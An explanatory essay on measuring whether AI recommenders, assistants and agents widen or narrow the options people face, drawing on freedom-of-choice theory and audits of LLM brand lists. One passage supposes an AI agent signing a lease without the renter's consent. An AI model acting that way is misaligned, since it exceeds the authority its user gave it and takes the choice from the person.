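# Measuring whether AI intermediaries expand or shrink the options people face

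## What an option set is and how an intermediary changes it

An option set is all the options a person has when making a choice, such as the jobs a graduate could take, the flats a tenant could rent, or the films a viewer could watch tonight. Economists also call it an opportunity set or a menu. An intermediary is a system that determines which of the available options a person sees or gets. Recommender systems, which pick items to show each user, are intermediaries, as are search engines, shopping assistants, and software agents that buy or book things for someone.

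Companies and researchers usually judge an intermediary by the resulting choices, based on whether people clicked, bought something or said they were pleased. Older work in economics and philosophy suggests looking at the option set itself, which is everything the person could have chosen, and comparing it with the set they would have had without the intermediary. The two methods can give different results because people can make the same choice from very different sets.

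### One choice, several histories

In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, a survey of how economists measure freedom of choice, Foster (2010) imagines Jill, a new graduate who has just chosen teaching as a career. A conventional evaluation would record her salary, her benefits and the sort of life that teachers lead. That evaluation would be the same if Jill would rather have been a civil engineer but her society had ruled out engineering and most other occupations because it considered them wrong for women. In two other versions, Jill might become a teacher because people in her small village press her to follow a local chieftain's wishes, or because a government functionary picks the job for her.

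Foster calls these kinds of interference agenda manipulation (someone limits the options), preference manipulation (someone distorts what the chooser wants) and choice manipulation (someone else makes the selection). Software can do all three. A rental site that leaves shared houses out of its results limits the options, a page that flags one flat as "almost gone" influences the renter's preferences, and an agent that signs for a flat makes the selection. Signing is ordinary delegation if the renter asked for it and can still say no. Otherwise, the renter is in the same position as Jill with her functionary.

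Interference can reduce a person's freedom in two ways. *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights*, by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2004), distinguishes them with the example of Rima, who has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities order her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway, but under compulsion. Sen calls this a violation of the process aspect of freedom, which concerns how a choice comes about. If they make her stay at home and polish other people's shoes, she also loses much of the opportunity aspect, which concerns what she is able to do. Sen allows that the order to go out may also reduce Rima's opportunity, since having alternatives can be part of what an opportunity is.

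A measure of option sets mostly measures opportunity. It can distinguish between people who end up in the same state but had different options. *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005) gives the example of Gandhi, who was as undernourished during a fast as a famine victim but could have eaten. Such a measure captures much less about process. If an agent found its user a wide range of good flats but signed a lease without asking, no score for the range would reflect the problem.

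Standard economic theory values a budget set (all the bundles of goods a consumer can afford) by the one bundle the consumer picks. Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice* that the theory would therefore treat the consumer as equally well off if every other bundle vanished. Some economists go further and infer that a person's freedom changes only if the bundle they pick changes. Sen calls this a non sequitur, because how much freedom someone has is a separate question from how much that freedom contributes to their well-being.

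If Jill wants to be a civil engineer and becomes one, it is fair to ask why she should care about the jobs she would have turned down. Foster reports two replies. One is that having more options is valuable in itself. The other, which seems more persuasive for practical purposes, is that Jill may be unsure which job she wants. If she might turn out to prefer teaching, a set with both jobs is worth more to her than a set with either alone. Foster adds that the extra options must have some positive value and that the effort of deciding among them must not outweigh the benefit, which matters a good deal for any tool with a search box.

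### From the catalogue to the choice

Marketing researchers have long described choice as a narrowing through nested sets. *Consideration Set Influences on Consumer Decision-Making and Choice* (Shocker, Ben-Akiva and colleagues, 1991) describes a consumer who starts from everything on the market, knows of some of it, seriously considers a few items and picks one. Most of that narrowing happens in the consumer's head, but with an intermediary much of it happens in software, so the sequence of sets needs to be slightly different.

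| Set | What it holds | For a renter |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Everything that exists in the domain, listed without relying on the intermediary | Every home to let in the city |
| Feasible set | The part of the catalogue this person could really obtain, given price, stock, eligibility and location | Homes with a rent the renter can pay and a landlord who would accept them |
| Presented set | The options the intermediary shows | Homes on the results page |
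| Consideration set | The options that the person, or the agent acting for them, actually weighs | The few listings the renter reads properly |

People choose from the consideration set. The sets do not always nest as the table suggests. A results page can show a flat that someone else rented last week, which puts an infeasible option into the presented set, and a renter can consider a flat that a friend mentioned but no site listed.

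Very few options remain in the late stages of a choice. Shocker and colleagues cite a review of many product categories in which the average consumer considered between two and eight brands, and usually three to six. They also cite a 1978 analysis by the marketing scholar John Hauser, in which knowing what a consumer considered accounted for 78% of the explainable uncertainty in choices, and preferences among the considered items accounted for the other 22%. In an experiment by Prakash Nedungadi, one of the paper's co-authors, prompting people with certain brands changed what they were likely to choose without changing how they rated the brands. These are old results about shoppers and their memories, so the exact percentages should not be applied to a chatbot. But they suggest that whoever selects the last few options has a lot of influence over the choice, even without changing how people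 rate those options.

### Where an intermediary adds options and where it removes them

An intermediary can add options at every link. Sometimes it creates them. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the political philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) writes that people can do things to one another through such a system only because the system makes those things possible. His example is generative AI, which let people communicate in ways they could not have months before. More often the options already exist and the intermediary makes them easier to find or buy. Amazon's Shop Direct offers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, according to *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026). Amazon's software will complete the purchase for tens of millions of these products if the shopper asks. The paper also cites work by Zheng and others (2025)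 on how tools that suggest search queries can widen the range of products people consider and the variety they consume.

Intermediaries also remove options at the same links. A platform that bans someone shrinks that person's feasible set, and Lazar notes that the ban may shut them out of a vital market. Ranking, filtering, paid placement and a platform's preference for its own products all shape the presented set. Removal is not always regrettable, because taking an option away from some people can protect others. When users of Meta's virtual world harassed one another, the company stopped avatars from entering each other's personal space.

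Enlarging the set of options presented can also shrink the set people consider. Guo and colleagues cite a field experiment by Long and others (2025) in which longer recommendation lists could reduce purchases, partly because they discouraged some shoppers from starting to search, so those shoppers considered no options at all.

Guo and colleagues model the difference between an AI assistant and an AI agent. A market has three products, A, B and C, in descending order of quality, and a platform carries two of them. Without AI, shoppers compare only those two. An AI assistant compares all three and shows each shopper the best two for that shopper. An AI agent compares all three and picks one, which the shopper can only approve or refuse. The agent's consideration set, the three products it compares, is inside the software, where neither the shopper nor an outside researcher can easily inspect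 it.

In the model, the assistant leaves some shoppers worse off even though it ranks the options correctly. These shoppers used to buy A when the alternative was C. When the assistant shows them A and B, they switch to B, even though A has become cheaper. The price gap between A and B stands out more than the quality gap, so they give up more in quality than they save. This result is theoretical and rests on the assumption that people overweight whatever stands out. If they do, checking that the best option is still on the list is not enough to show that the list serves them well.

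### Why clicks, accuracy and satisfaction miss a removed option

Click rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the system displayed an item, so it leaves out items the system never displays. Suppose 100 visitors each see the same ten homes and click 50 times in total. That is 50 clicks on 1,000 displays, a rate of 5%. If the site then drops a shared house that got only one click, there are 49 clicks on 900 displays, and the rate rises to about 5.4%. The site's measure improves even though the one visitor who wanted the shared house no longer sees it.

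Accuracy has a related problem, which starts in the data. Most academic tests of recommenders are offline, meaning researchers hide part of a log of past behaviour and check whether the system can predict it. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, cite a finding that more than 70% of published recommender studies rely on offline tests. These tests usually count an item as irrelevant if the log holds no response to it. But Otero and Parapar (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, point out that many of those items were never shown to the user. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) attributes part of this gap to the previous recommender, which controlled what people saw when the log was made. Researchers therefore can't tell from a missing click whether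 the item was unwanted or unseen. As a result, a new system gets no credit for recommending a good item that the previous one left out, and is not penalised for leaving it out again.

Otero and Parapar try to fill the gap with a language model, which writes a profile of each user's tastes and then judges items that have no label. To keep the work manageable, the model judges only items that at least one of the 31 tested recommender runs ranked near the top. This is reasonable for comparing recommenders with each other, but an item that none of them ranked near the top still goes unjudged.

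Economists meet the same difficulty when they infer preferences from choices. A patient's choice of hospital reveals little about the patient's preferences if nobody recorded which hospitals the referring doctor offered. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) write in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* that a choice from a set of one reveals nothing about preferences. They knew every deductible available in a car insurance market, and their model could explain the choices of more than three in four households only if the household had chosen from part of that list. Without the full list, they would have had nothing to compare the choices with. Even with it, the data could not show whether the insurer had failed to quote the other deductibles or the household had ruled them out.

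Satisfaction also fails as a measure, because people rarely miss what they never knew about. A user must notice an AI system's choice before correcting it, and Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) argue in *AI-Resilient Interfaces* that omissions are especially hard to notice. Glassman searched Google for how the chance of having fraternal twins varies with the mother's age. The AI answer gave rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for older mothers, looked well sourced, and agreed with what she expected. When she opened the source page, she found that the answer had left out a still higher rate for younger women and the fact that all the figures came from women using assisted reproduction. If Google had asked her to rate the answer before then, she might well have rated it highly.

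Satisfaction can become even less informative over time. Sen observes that people who live with long deprivation often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems realistic, so measuring their contentment reveals little of the deprivation. Sen is describing severe poverty, which is far more serious than a dull list of films, but a milder form of the same effect may well occur if users come to want roughly what a system has always shown them.

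The narrowing can also happen before anyone starts recording. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at twenty large retailers. In the day after an assistant recommended a product or store, 89% of visits to the store showed no trace of the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search. When a shopper arrives through a search, the retailer's log doesn't show the assistant's recommendation. Yet when the assistant had named a specific product and the shopper later opened product pages at that store, those pages included the named product on 44% of days, compared with 1.5% for a product named in a matched answer to someone else. Iannelli and Ai work for a company, Scrunch AI, withhold their sample sizes as commercially sensitive, and had no data on purchases. Still, the gap between 44% and 1.5% is hard to attribute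 to chance.

### Two lists of flats

Suppose a renter will see one of two lists of homes. The search page's list, B, has six: five studios in the same tower (s1 to s5) and a two-bedroom flat in the suburbs (t). The assistant's list, A, has three: the studio s1, the suburban flat t, and a room in a shared house (h). Each home's quality, scored out of 10, depends on what turns out to matter most to the renter.

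| Home | On list | If price matters most | If commute matters most | If space matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (studio) | A and B | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| s2 (studio) | B | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| s3, s4, s5 (studios, each) | B | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| t (suburban two-bedroom) | A and B | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| h (room in shared house) | A | 9 | 5 | 4 |

A renter who cares most about space takes t from either list. The click, the lease and the satisfaction score would be the same in both cases, so none of them could be used to tell which list the renter had seen. B has six homes, but five are studios in one building. A has only three, but each is a different kind and one is missing from B. Which list gives the renter more choice depends on whether the ranking rule counts the options or takes into account what the renter might come to prefer.

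## Choosing a baseline and recording what the intermediary shows

Comparing the renter's two lists was easy because the example supplied both lists and described every home on them. With a real service, an evaluator has to collect this information before scoring. They need a catalogue, a way to tell which options the person could actually get, a baseline to compare the service with, and enough repeated answers to know what the service usually shows. A mistake at any of these steps can make a service that hides options appear to expand them, or the reverse.

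### Listing what exists

The catalogue should come from a source other than the system under study. Suppose a city has 200 homes to let and an assistant only ever mentions 50 of them. If a researcher builds the catalogue from the assistant's answers, the assistant will appear to cover every home, even though it omits 150.

Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, make an independent list of brands the first step in auditing which ones language models recommend. For each type of product, they took the main brands from BrandZ, a commercial source of data on brand strength, and added large competitors from market-share figures. They also added brands that came up in trial runs of the models, so their own list was not fully independent. These additions don't hide any omissions, but they lower the share of brands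 that appear to be omitted. If the models never recommend four of the ten brands on an outside list, they omit 40% of it. Adding two brands that the models do recommend lowers the figure to four in twelve, or 33%. It would be cleaner to report the share for the outside list alone. Outside lists also go out of date, and the market-share survey for cordless drills was from 2017.

On social media, the obvious place to look for a catalogue is the data service a platform offers researchers. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested two of these services by running test accounts on TikTok and Instagram, saving every post the platforms recommended, and looking for those posts in the official research data. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with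 at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the posts in the Instagram feed came from smaller accounts. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100 followers, which would exclude only about 2.5% of the posts in that feed.

Deletion caused further losses. Within weeks, 23% of the TikTok posts were no longer available. Political posts disappeared faster, with 54% still online at the last check compared with 79% of the rest. A catalogue compiled months later will therefore lack options that people had, so it is best to compile it while collecting the lists.

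### Deciding what counts as an option and who could get it

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one option, such as whether five studios in one tower are five options or one. Malthouse and colleagues counted brands, so they merged spelling variants and product lines under each brand name. This suits a question about brands, but it counts a cheap drill and an expensive drill from the same maker as one option. The unit should match what the person is choosing between, and researchers should choose it before they see any results.

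Matching names to the catalogue introduces its own errors. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) searched the answers of AI search engines for brand names from a fixed list. This method misses brands that appear under an abbreviation, and it can mistake an ordinary word for a brand, such as "on" for On, a running-shoe company on their list.

An intermediary can show options that nobody can get because its listings are out of date, or because an AI system misreads what is on offer. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) gives a simple model of such misreading. A person is choosing from a menu S, but the AI works from its interpretation of the menu, I(S), which may omit some options in S and include others that are not in S. The AI then recommends the option in I(S) that ranks highest in its fixed order of preference. The model's one restriction on the interpretation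 is monotonicity: if every option in S is also in a larger menu T, then every option in I(S) must also be in I(T). In one example, someone asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, and the AI recommends one from a political science journal because it interprets "economics" more broadly than the person does.

A second example shows how hard such errors are to detect from the AI's behaviour alone. The AI ranks three options, x above y above z, but misreads x as y, y as z, and z as x. If the person can choose between y and z, the AI reads the menu as z and x and recommends x, which isn't available. It recommends an unavailable option for four of the seven possible menus, including this one. Yet its mistakes are systematic, because it applies the same ranking every time and never reads two different menus as the same one. Kops and Tsakas call recommendations grounded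 if they always come from the real menu. A researcher can check this only by knowing the real menu.

The record should show whether each option on a list was in this person's feasible set at that moment. One easy way to check is to ask the user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had people ask a chatbot for five restaurants and then asked them whether the restaurants were real and nearby. Feasibility should be recorded for the baseline options too. Otherwise an assistant that correctly leaves out flats the renter can't afford will seem to be taking options away.

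### Choosing what to compare the list with

Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* that any causal measure of a recommender must specify an intervention, an outcome and a way of turning the outcome into a number. Here, the intervention is to replace the intermediary with the baseline, the outcome is the option set, and a scoring rule turns that set into a number. The claim that an assistant narrows people's choices has no definite meaning without a baseline.

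The assistant gave the renter list A, which held a studio (s1), a suburban flat (t) and a room in a shared house (h). Whether this list expanded or shrank the renter's options depends on what the renter would have seen instead.

| Baseline | Homes the renter would see | What list A adds | What list A leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intermediary: notice boards and friends | s1, t | h | Nothing |
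| Earlier interface: the search page (list B) | s1 to s5, t | h | s2 to s5 |
| Union of the assistant and the search page | s1 to s5, t, h | Nothing | s2 to s5 |
| The renter's own choices: alerts from letting agents they picked | s1, s2, h | t | s2 |

Random selection is another possible baseline. Three of these seven homes drawn at random would include the shared house 43% of the time and cover an average of 1.9 of the three kinds of home, whereas List A always covers all three.

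Using no intermediary as the baseline tests whether people are better off with the system at all, which is probably what they care about most. But nobody can observe what a particular user would have found alone, so experimenters use a control group. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes experiments by Matt and others in which customers of an online music store saw one of several recommenders or none. In the first experiment, sales were more diverse with every recommender except the one that used content-based filtering, which suggests items similar to those a person already likes. In a follow-up, random recommendations increased diversity across the store, one form of collaborative filtering (which relies on the tastes of similar customers) reduced it, and the other recommenders made no difference. Sales are only an indirect sign of which options the customers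 had.

An earlier interface is easier to observe if the platform still offers it. On social media, this is usually the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that moving every user to a chronological feed would increase the diversity of attention across the system about ten times as much as the changes in user behaviour it also considers. Users would retweet less on average, but they would engage more in about a third of the months. A comparison based on a single month could therefore get the direction of an effect wrong.

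Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, base their comparison on the person's own choices. Their "baseline feed" is what a user would see without filtering, such as posts in time order from the accounts the user follows. They propose that a platform's feed should stay close enough to this baseline that a user would make similar decisions after seeing either. The baseline differs from user to user, so regulators don't have to decide what everyone should see. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who follows conspiracy theorists gets a baseline full of conspiracy theories. People also often find accounts to follow through the platform's suggestions, so the baseline may already contain much of the influence it is supposed to reveal.

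The union of the options that several intermediaries show, which researchers have used for search engines, gives a broad baseline without requiring a full catalogue. But if the union includes the system under study, that system can never show an option outside the baseline, and any option that every service leaves out is missing from the baseline too. A later study of AI agents' taste uses random selection, which helps to show whether a system favours some options over others. Random selection is a poor guide to what people would otherwise have had, since hardly anyone picks flats or films at random.

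Whether Netflix's recommender broadens or narrows viewing depends on the baseline. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the viewing of two million US users who could choose from about 7,000 titles, and estimated what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender. Viewing would fall by 12% if everyone were shown the most popular titles, and by 4% with matrix factorization, the method Netflix had used about ten years earlier. In both cases it would become much less diverse. With random recommendations, viewing would fall by 16% but become very slightly more diverse. The model's predictions matched a randomised experiment fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86. Netflix employed or paid all six authors. The study measured the diversity of what people watched, not of what they could easily have found.

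Anyone who reports only one baseline can usually find one that gives the answer they want. Reporting at least two is safer, provided the system could plausibly do badly against one of them.

### Asking the same question many times

A language model may give different answers when someone repeats a question, whereas a search page usually gives much the same results when reloaded. Schulte and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity about phone plans, running shoes, laptops and selling a house. They measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of brands that appeared in both by the number of distinct brands across the two. By this measure, the renter's lists A and B have an overlap of 2/7, or 0.29.

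When Schulte and colleagues repeated a question within 24 hours, the average overlap ranged from 0.33 for running shoes to 0.48 for laptops. They left out house sales, where many answers named no brand. Answers from consecutive days overlapped slightly more, at 0.45 to 0.59, so most of the variation probably comes from randomness in the systems rather than from news or updates. Overlap also depended heavily on the wording of the question, with some questions producing nearly the same brands every time and others having overlaps below 0.2.

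They recommend at least seven runs per question per day, because by then the standard error of a brand's appearance rate falls below 0.10. The recommendation is based on resampling a pool of only ten runs, and it looks optimistic for brands that appear in some runs but not others. If the runs are independent and a brand appears half the time, the standard error after seven runs is 0.19, and it takes 25 runs to reach 0.10. One of the authors is affiliated with a company, Aurora Intelligence.

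Confirming an omission takes even more runs. If a brand is missing from all seven answers, it could still appear in up to 35% of answers overall, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 40 answers without it, that limit falls to about 7%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) recommends publishing such ranges, for example reporting a website's share of citations as 6%, plus or minus two percentage points. To calculate the range, researchers should resample whole answers, because items in the same answer tend to appear together.

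Repeating a query shows what the service tends to offer, but each person usually sees only one answer. If a researcher pools 40 lists of five brands and finds 15 different brands, a shopper who asks once still gets five. Scoring each list separately and then averaging the scores is therefore better than scoring the pool.

### What 1,200 lists of brands contained

Malthouse and colleagues used repeated sampling on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. They told each model they were looking for a cordless drill, a hiking jacket, a coffee maker, cat food or a boat cruise, and asked for up to five brands. They made each request 40 times in separate sessions, which produced 1,200 lists, or 240 per category.

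They calculated two numbers for every brand. Brand Recommendation Probability (BRP@k) is the share of lists that have the brand among the first k entries. Mean Reciprocal Rank (MRR) also takes the brand's position into account:

BRP@k = (number of lists with the brand in the first k places) ÷ n

MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of lists, r₁ is the brand's position in the first list, and so on. If a list doesn't include the brand, its term is zero. Suppose a brand comes first in two of ten lists and third in three others. Its BRP@5 is 5/10, or 0.5, and its MRR is (2 × 1 + 3 × 1/3) ÷ 10, or 0.3. A brand that came first in three lists and was missing from the other seven would have the same MRR, although shoppers would see it in three lists instead of five. BRP is therefore more useful for judging which options people have, and MRR helps show which ones they are likely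 to notice.

The models never listed many well-known brands, including L.L.Bean, Eddie Bauer and REI Co-op jackets, Craftsman and Black+Decker drills, and Braun and Philips coffee makers. Every list of drills included DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. Since a list could hold only five brands, all 240 lists must have contained the same five in varying order. A shopper who asked several of these models about drills would have got no new brands. The paper also reports a perfect BRP for five cruise lines, which can't be exactly right because Disney Cruise Line appeared in a few of the lists too.

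Fame explained little of this. Disney scored much higher than Viking on how readily consumers think of the brand (111 against 70), but the models recommended Viking far more prominently. For drills and jackets, they tended to favour expensive brands over mass-market ones, which could matter to shoppers on a budget. Across 82 brands, the best predictor of a high MRR was how often people searched Google for the brand together with the product type. This is only a correlation, and both the searches and the MRR could reflect existing interest in the brand.

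Malthouse and colleagues then tested whether describing a need would bring missing brands back. They wrote 20 requests for each category, such as one from a teacher who wanted a tough, affordable waterproof jacket for school trips. Craftsman, which had never appeared before, was in 35.4% of the lists of drills, and L.L.Bean was in 5.4% of the lists of jackets. When the requests used phrases from the brands' marketing, Craftsman's share rose to 81.3% and L.L.Bean's to 88.5%. The models evidently had information about both brands but seldom used it in response to an ordinary request. For most shoppers, this is little better than leaving the brands out entirely, since someone who already knows a brand's marketing phrases has little need for the recommendation.

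These results cover only two brands, which the researchers picked because the models had left them out. The paper also describes the requests inconsistently, as drawn from a general library in its results section and as written specially for the two brands in its discussion of limitations. If they were written for the two brands, 35.4% and 5.4% may be too high for typical shoppers. All the models ran without web search, so their lists reflect what they had learned in training. An assistant that searches shops and reviews before answering could well produce different lists.

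### Collecting the lists

Malthouse and colleagues collected their lists through APIs, which let other software query a model. This method is the easiest to repeat on a large scale, but most people use an app or website, where the company may add hidden instructions, tools and memories of earlier chats. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, gave seven chatbot systems the same test questions through both routes. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API, and the systems' ranking changed considerably. Neither copying the chatbots' publicly circulated instructions into the API nor changing the available settings closed the accuracy gap.

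Those tests concerned right and wrong answers, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap would be for lists of options. In a closer comparison, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026, *Challenges of Auditing*) asked GPT-5.4 fifty health questions, three times each through the API and three times through ChatGPT, and compared the websites that the answers cited. Repeated answers through the same route overlapped by 39% on average, while answers through different routes overlapped by 29.8%. Most of the disagreement was therefore ordinary variation between runs, but the choice of route added about nine percentage points. Asking each question only once through each route would not have separated these two effects.

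Test accounts, which researchers set up and control, capture what the real website or app displays. Wang, Baumann and colleagues opened a fresh browser profile for each trial, turned off personalisation, and sent each question through both routes within seconds, so that an update could not affect only one of them. However, an account with no history shows only what a new user would see, and automated accounts may break a company's terms of service. Companies sometimes change a model without announcing it or changing its name, as Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, so every record needs a date as well as a version.

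Browser extensions can record pages as real users see them, including the effects of their past activity. They can also alter a page, as in one experiment with Amazon shoppers. But an extension on a laptop doesn't capture what someone sees in a phone app, and a website redesign can break the software that reads the page. People who agree to install one may also be unusually interested in technology or relaxed about privacy.

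A panel of consenting users can report from their own accounts without installing anything. Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted in set questions and copied back the answers. When asked which companies the user might like, the API named Tesla 93% of the time, while the users' own accounts named it 35% of the time. The models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, but a difference this large is a good reason not to treat API results as a record of what people see. It doesn't mean that personalisation gave each user more choice, because everyone still asked for five companies and the extra variety was between users.

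Panels also lose participants, and some who stay don't follow the instructions. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, 800 finished it, and some of the others said they had not wanted to create or log into a chatbot account. The researchers checked a sample of chat links and found earlier conversation in four of the 32 usable ones, even though the instructions had asked for a new chat each time. When they replaced real users with invented profiles, the answers tended to vary even more, so a researcher who relied on invented users would probably overestimate how much the options differ from one person to the next.

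## Scoring a set by counting its options

Once an evaluator has recorded which options a service shows, the easiest way to score the list is to count them. The search page, with six homes, then scores higher than the assistant, with three, even though five of the six are studios in one tower. Two economists proved in 1990 that anyone who accepts three mild-sounding conditions has to measure freedom by counting options, although the method looks too crude to be taken seriously. Most later work on the subject tries to avoid that result, and each way of doing so requires someone to supply information that a simple count doesn't need.

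### Three axioms

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) look for a way to rank sets by the freedom they offer, without using the chooser's preferences. A ≽ B means that A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ~ B means that they tie. The ranking must be transitive, so if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C, and every set must tie with itself. They then add three axioms.

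| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference between no-choice situations | All sets with a single option offer the same freedom | {x} ~ {y} for all x and y |
| Strict monotonicity | Two options offer more freedom than either one alone | {x, y} ≻ {x} for all different x and y |
| Independence | Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared one, leaves their ranking unchanged | A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}, for any x in neither A nor B |

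The theorem is that only one ranking satisfies all three: A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B. The proof below follows Foster's, with the steps in a slightly different order.

1. Swapping one option for another changes nothing. Take two options, a and b, and a set C that contains neither. The indifference axiom gives {a} ~ {b}. Now add the members of C to both sides, one at a time. Independence preserves the tie each time, so {a} ∪ C ~ {b} ∪ C.
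2. Sets of the same size tie. If A and B are the same size, A can become B through a series of swaps, each replacing an option that only A has with one that only B has. Every swap leaves a tie, and transitivity joins the ties together.
3. An extra option always adds freedom. Take a set A, one of its members a, and a new option x. Strict monotonicity gives {a, x} ≻ {a}. Adding the rest of A to both sides gives A ∪ {x} ≻ A, again by independence.
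4. The larger set wins. If A is larger than B, pick a subset of A that is the same size as B. That subset ties with B by step 2, and A beats the subset by step 3, so A ≻ B.

Conversely, counting satisfies the axioms because every single-option set scores one, a two-option set scores more than a one-option set, and adding the same new option to two sets raises both scores by one. The proof also shows that every pair of sets can be ranked, which the axioms don't assume.

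The flats show where the argument goes wrong. A room in a shared house (h) and a studio (s2) tie when each is the only home on offer. Add another studio (s1) and the suburban flat (t) to both sides, and {h, s1, t} must tie with {s2, s1, t}. The first set is the assistant's whole list. The second is half of the search page's list, and each of the other three studios adds freedom, so the search page ranks higher. Most people would object to the tie between the two larger sets, because once a renter has one studio in the tower, a second studio there adds less than a room in a shared house does.

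### Why the result was a warning

Pattanaik and Xu didn't recommend the rule they derived. In their summary, they call it the "naive principle of simply counting the number of available options". Van Hees (2004) reports in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they saw the theorem as a sort of impossibility result, because the rule is so naive that at least one of the axioms must be wrong.

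Pattanaik and Xu suspected that the independence axiom was at fault. Someone who can travel only by train has as much freedom of choice as someone who can travel only in a blue car, namely none. If both are also offered a red car, independence requires that they still have equal freedom, although one can now choose between a train and a car and the other can choose only the car's colour. Sen instead blamed the decision to ignore preferences altogether.

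Foster weakens the axioms in turn to see which one produces the result. If a second option must never reduce freedom but need not increase it, the axioms allow only one ranking besides counting, and in that ranking all sets tie. If independence also applies only when people add a shared option, and not when they remove one, the axioms allow only counts with a cap. With a cap of three, for instance, a set of three options ties with a set of thirty. None of these rankings depends on what the options are, so Foster concludes that the indifference axiom is the main source of the result.

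That axiom would be hard to fault if options really were indistinguishable, and Foster reads the theorem as describing measurement when the evaluator has almost no information. But evaluators of a rental site know each home's address, rent and size, and have no good reason to ignore them.

### Merging near-duplicates

The most direct repair is to count kinds of option. Pattanaik and Xu proposed a rule of this type in 2000, and *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) explains how it works. Someone first decides which pairs of options are similar. The evaluator then splits the set into as few groups as possible, with every pair in a group being similar. The score is the number of groups.

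The phrase "as few as possible" is there because similarity doesn't always carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose two flats count as similar if their rents are within £100 of each other, and a list has flats at £900, £1,000 and £1,100. The £1,000 flat is similar to both others, but they are not similar to each other. The list needs two groups, so it scores two. It would still score two if the site hid the £1,000 flat, even though that might be the only one a particular renter liked.

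Bossert and colleagues say that objective judgement or social norms, not the individual chooser, should determine which options count as similar. To decide whether two political parties are similar, for example, one could compare their policies on tax, education, the environment and defence. For homes, an evaluator could compare type, district and rent band. The service under evaluation shouldn't set these categories, because finer ones would raise its score without giving anyone a new option.

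In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) base their similarity judgements on preferences instead. They study procedures, such as votes or systems for allocating homes, that turn people's reported preferences into an outcome. A person's menu is the set of outcomes they could bring about by varying their own report while everyone else's reports stay the same. The cardinal index counts the outcomes on the menu, but treats two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference they might have. If three people take turns to pick from three flats, the first person's index is three, the second's is two and the third's is one. The index is useful for thinking about scarce goods, where what one person can get depends on what others ask for.

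Basteck and Lojkine also show when counting is a good guide to how well people do. Suppose a person is equally likely to rank the n possible outcomes in any order, and the procedure always gives them the item they rank highest on their menu. Then a menu of m outcomes has an m/n chance of including their favourite, and a larger menu makes them more likely to get one of their top k outcomes, for any k below n. This is probably the best defence of counting, but it depends on tastes being completely unpredictable, whereas renters who dislike one studio in a tower, for example, tend to dislike the others too. The result also covers only procedures in which honest reporting is always the best policy, which isn't guaranteed with a recommender that learns from clicks.

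### Measuring how different the options are

A yes-or-no judgement of similarity doesn't record how much options differ. Van Hees points out that a choice between a blue train and a red bus scores the same as a choice between a blue train and a glass of red wine if all the items count as dissimilar. Several rules therefore use degrees of difference.

In *Freedom of Choice* (1993), Klemisch-Ahlert proposes comparing sets by their range. Each option is a point in a space whose dimensions might be rent, size and travel time, and a set offers more freedom if its points enclose a larger region. This requires a numerical scale for every attribute, which an evaluator can often take from the listings. The evaluator also has to decide which attributes to include, because the listings can't settle that.

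Range ignores everything between the extremes. Van Hees imagines opinions on a scale from left to right. A country that allows only the two most extreme opinions would have the same range as one that allows those two and many moderate ones. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this, arguing that freedom of speech is mainly about whether people can express extreme views. Van Hees replies that many Western countries prohibit only some far-right opinions, and the range rule would rate them as having less freedom of speech than a country that banned moderate ones. I think van Hees is right, and the problem is worse for a shopping site, where most customers want something in the middle. Klemisch-Ahlert also examines ways of combining range with a count, which would help.

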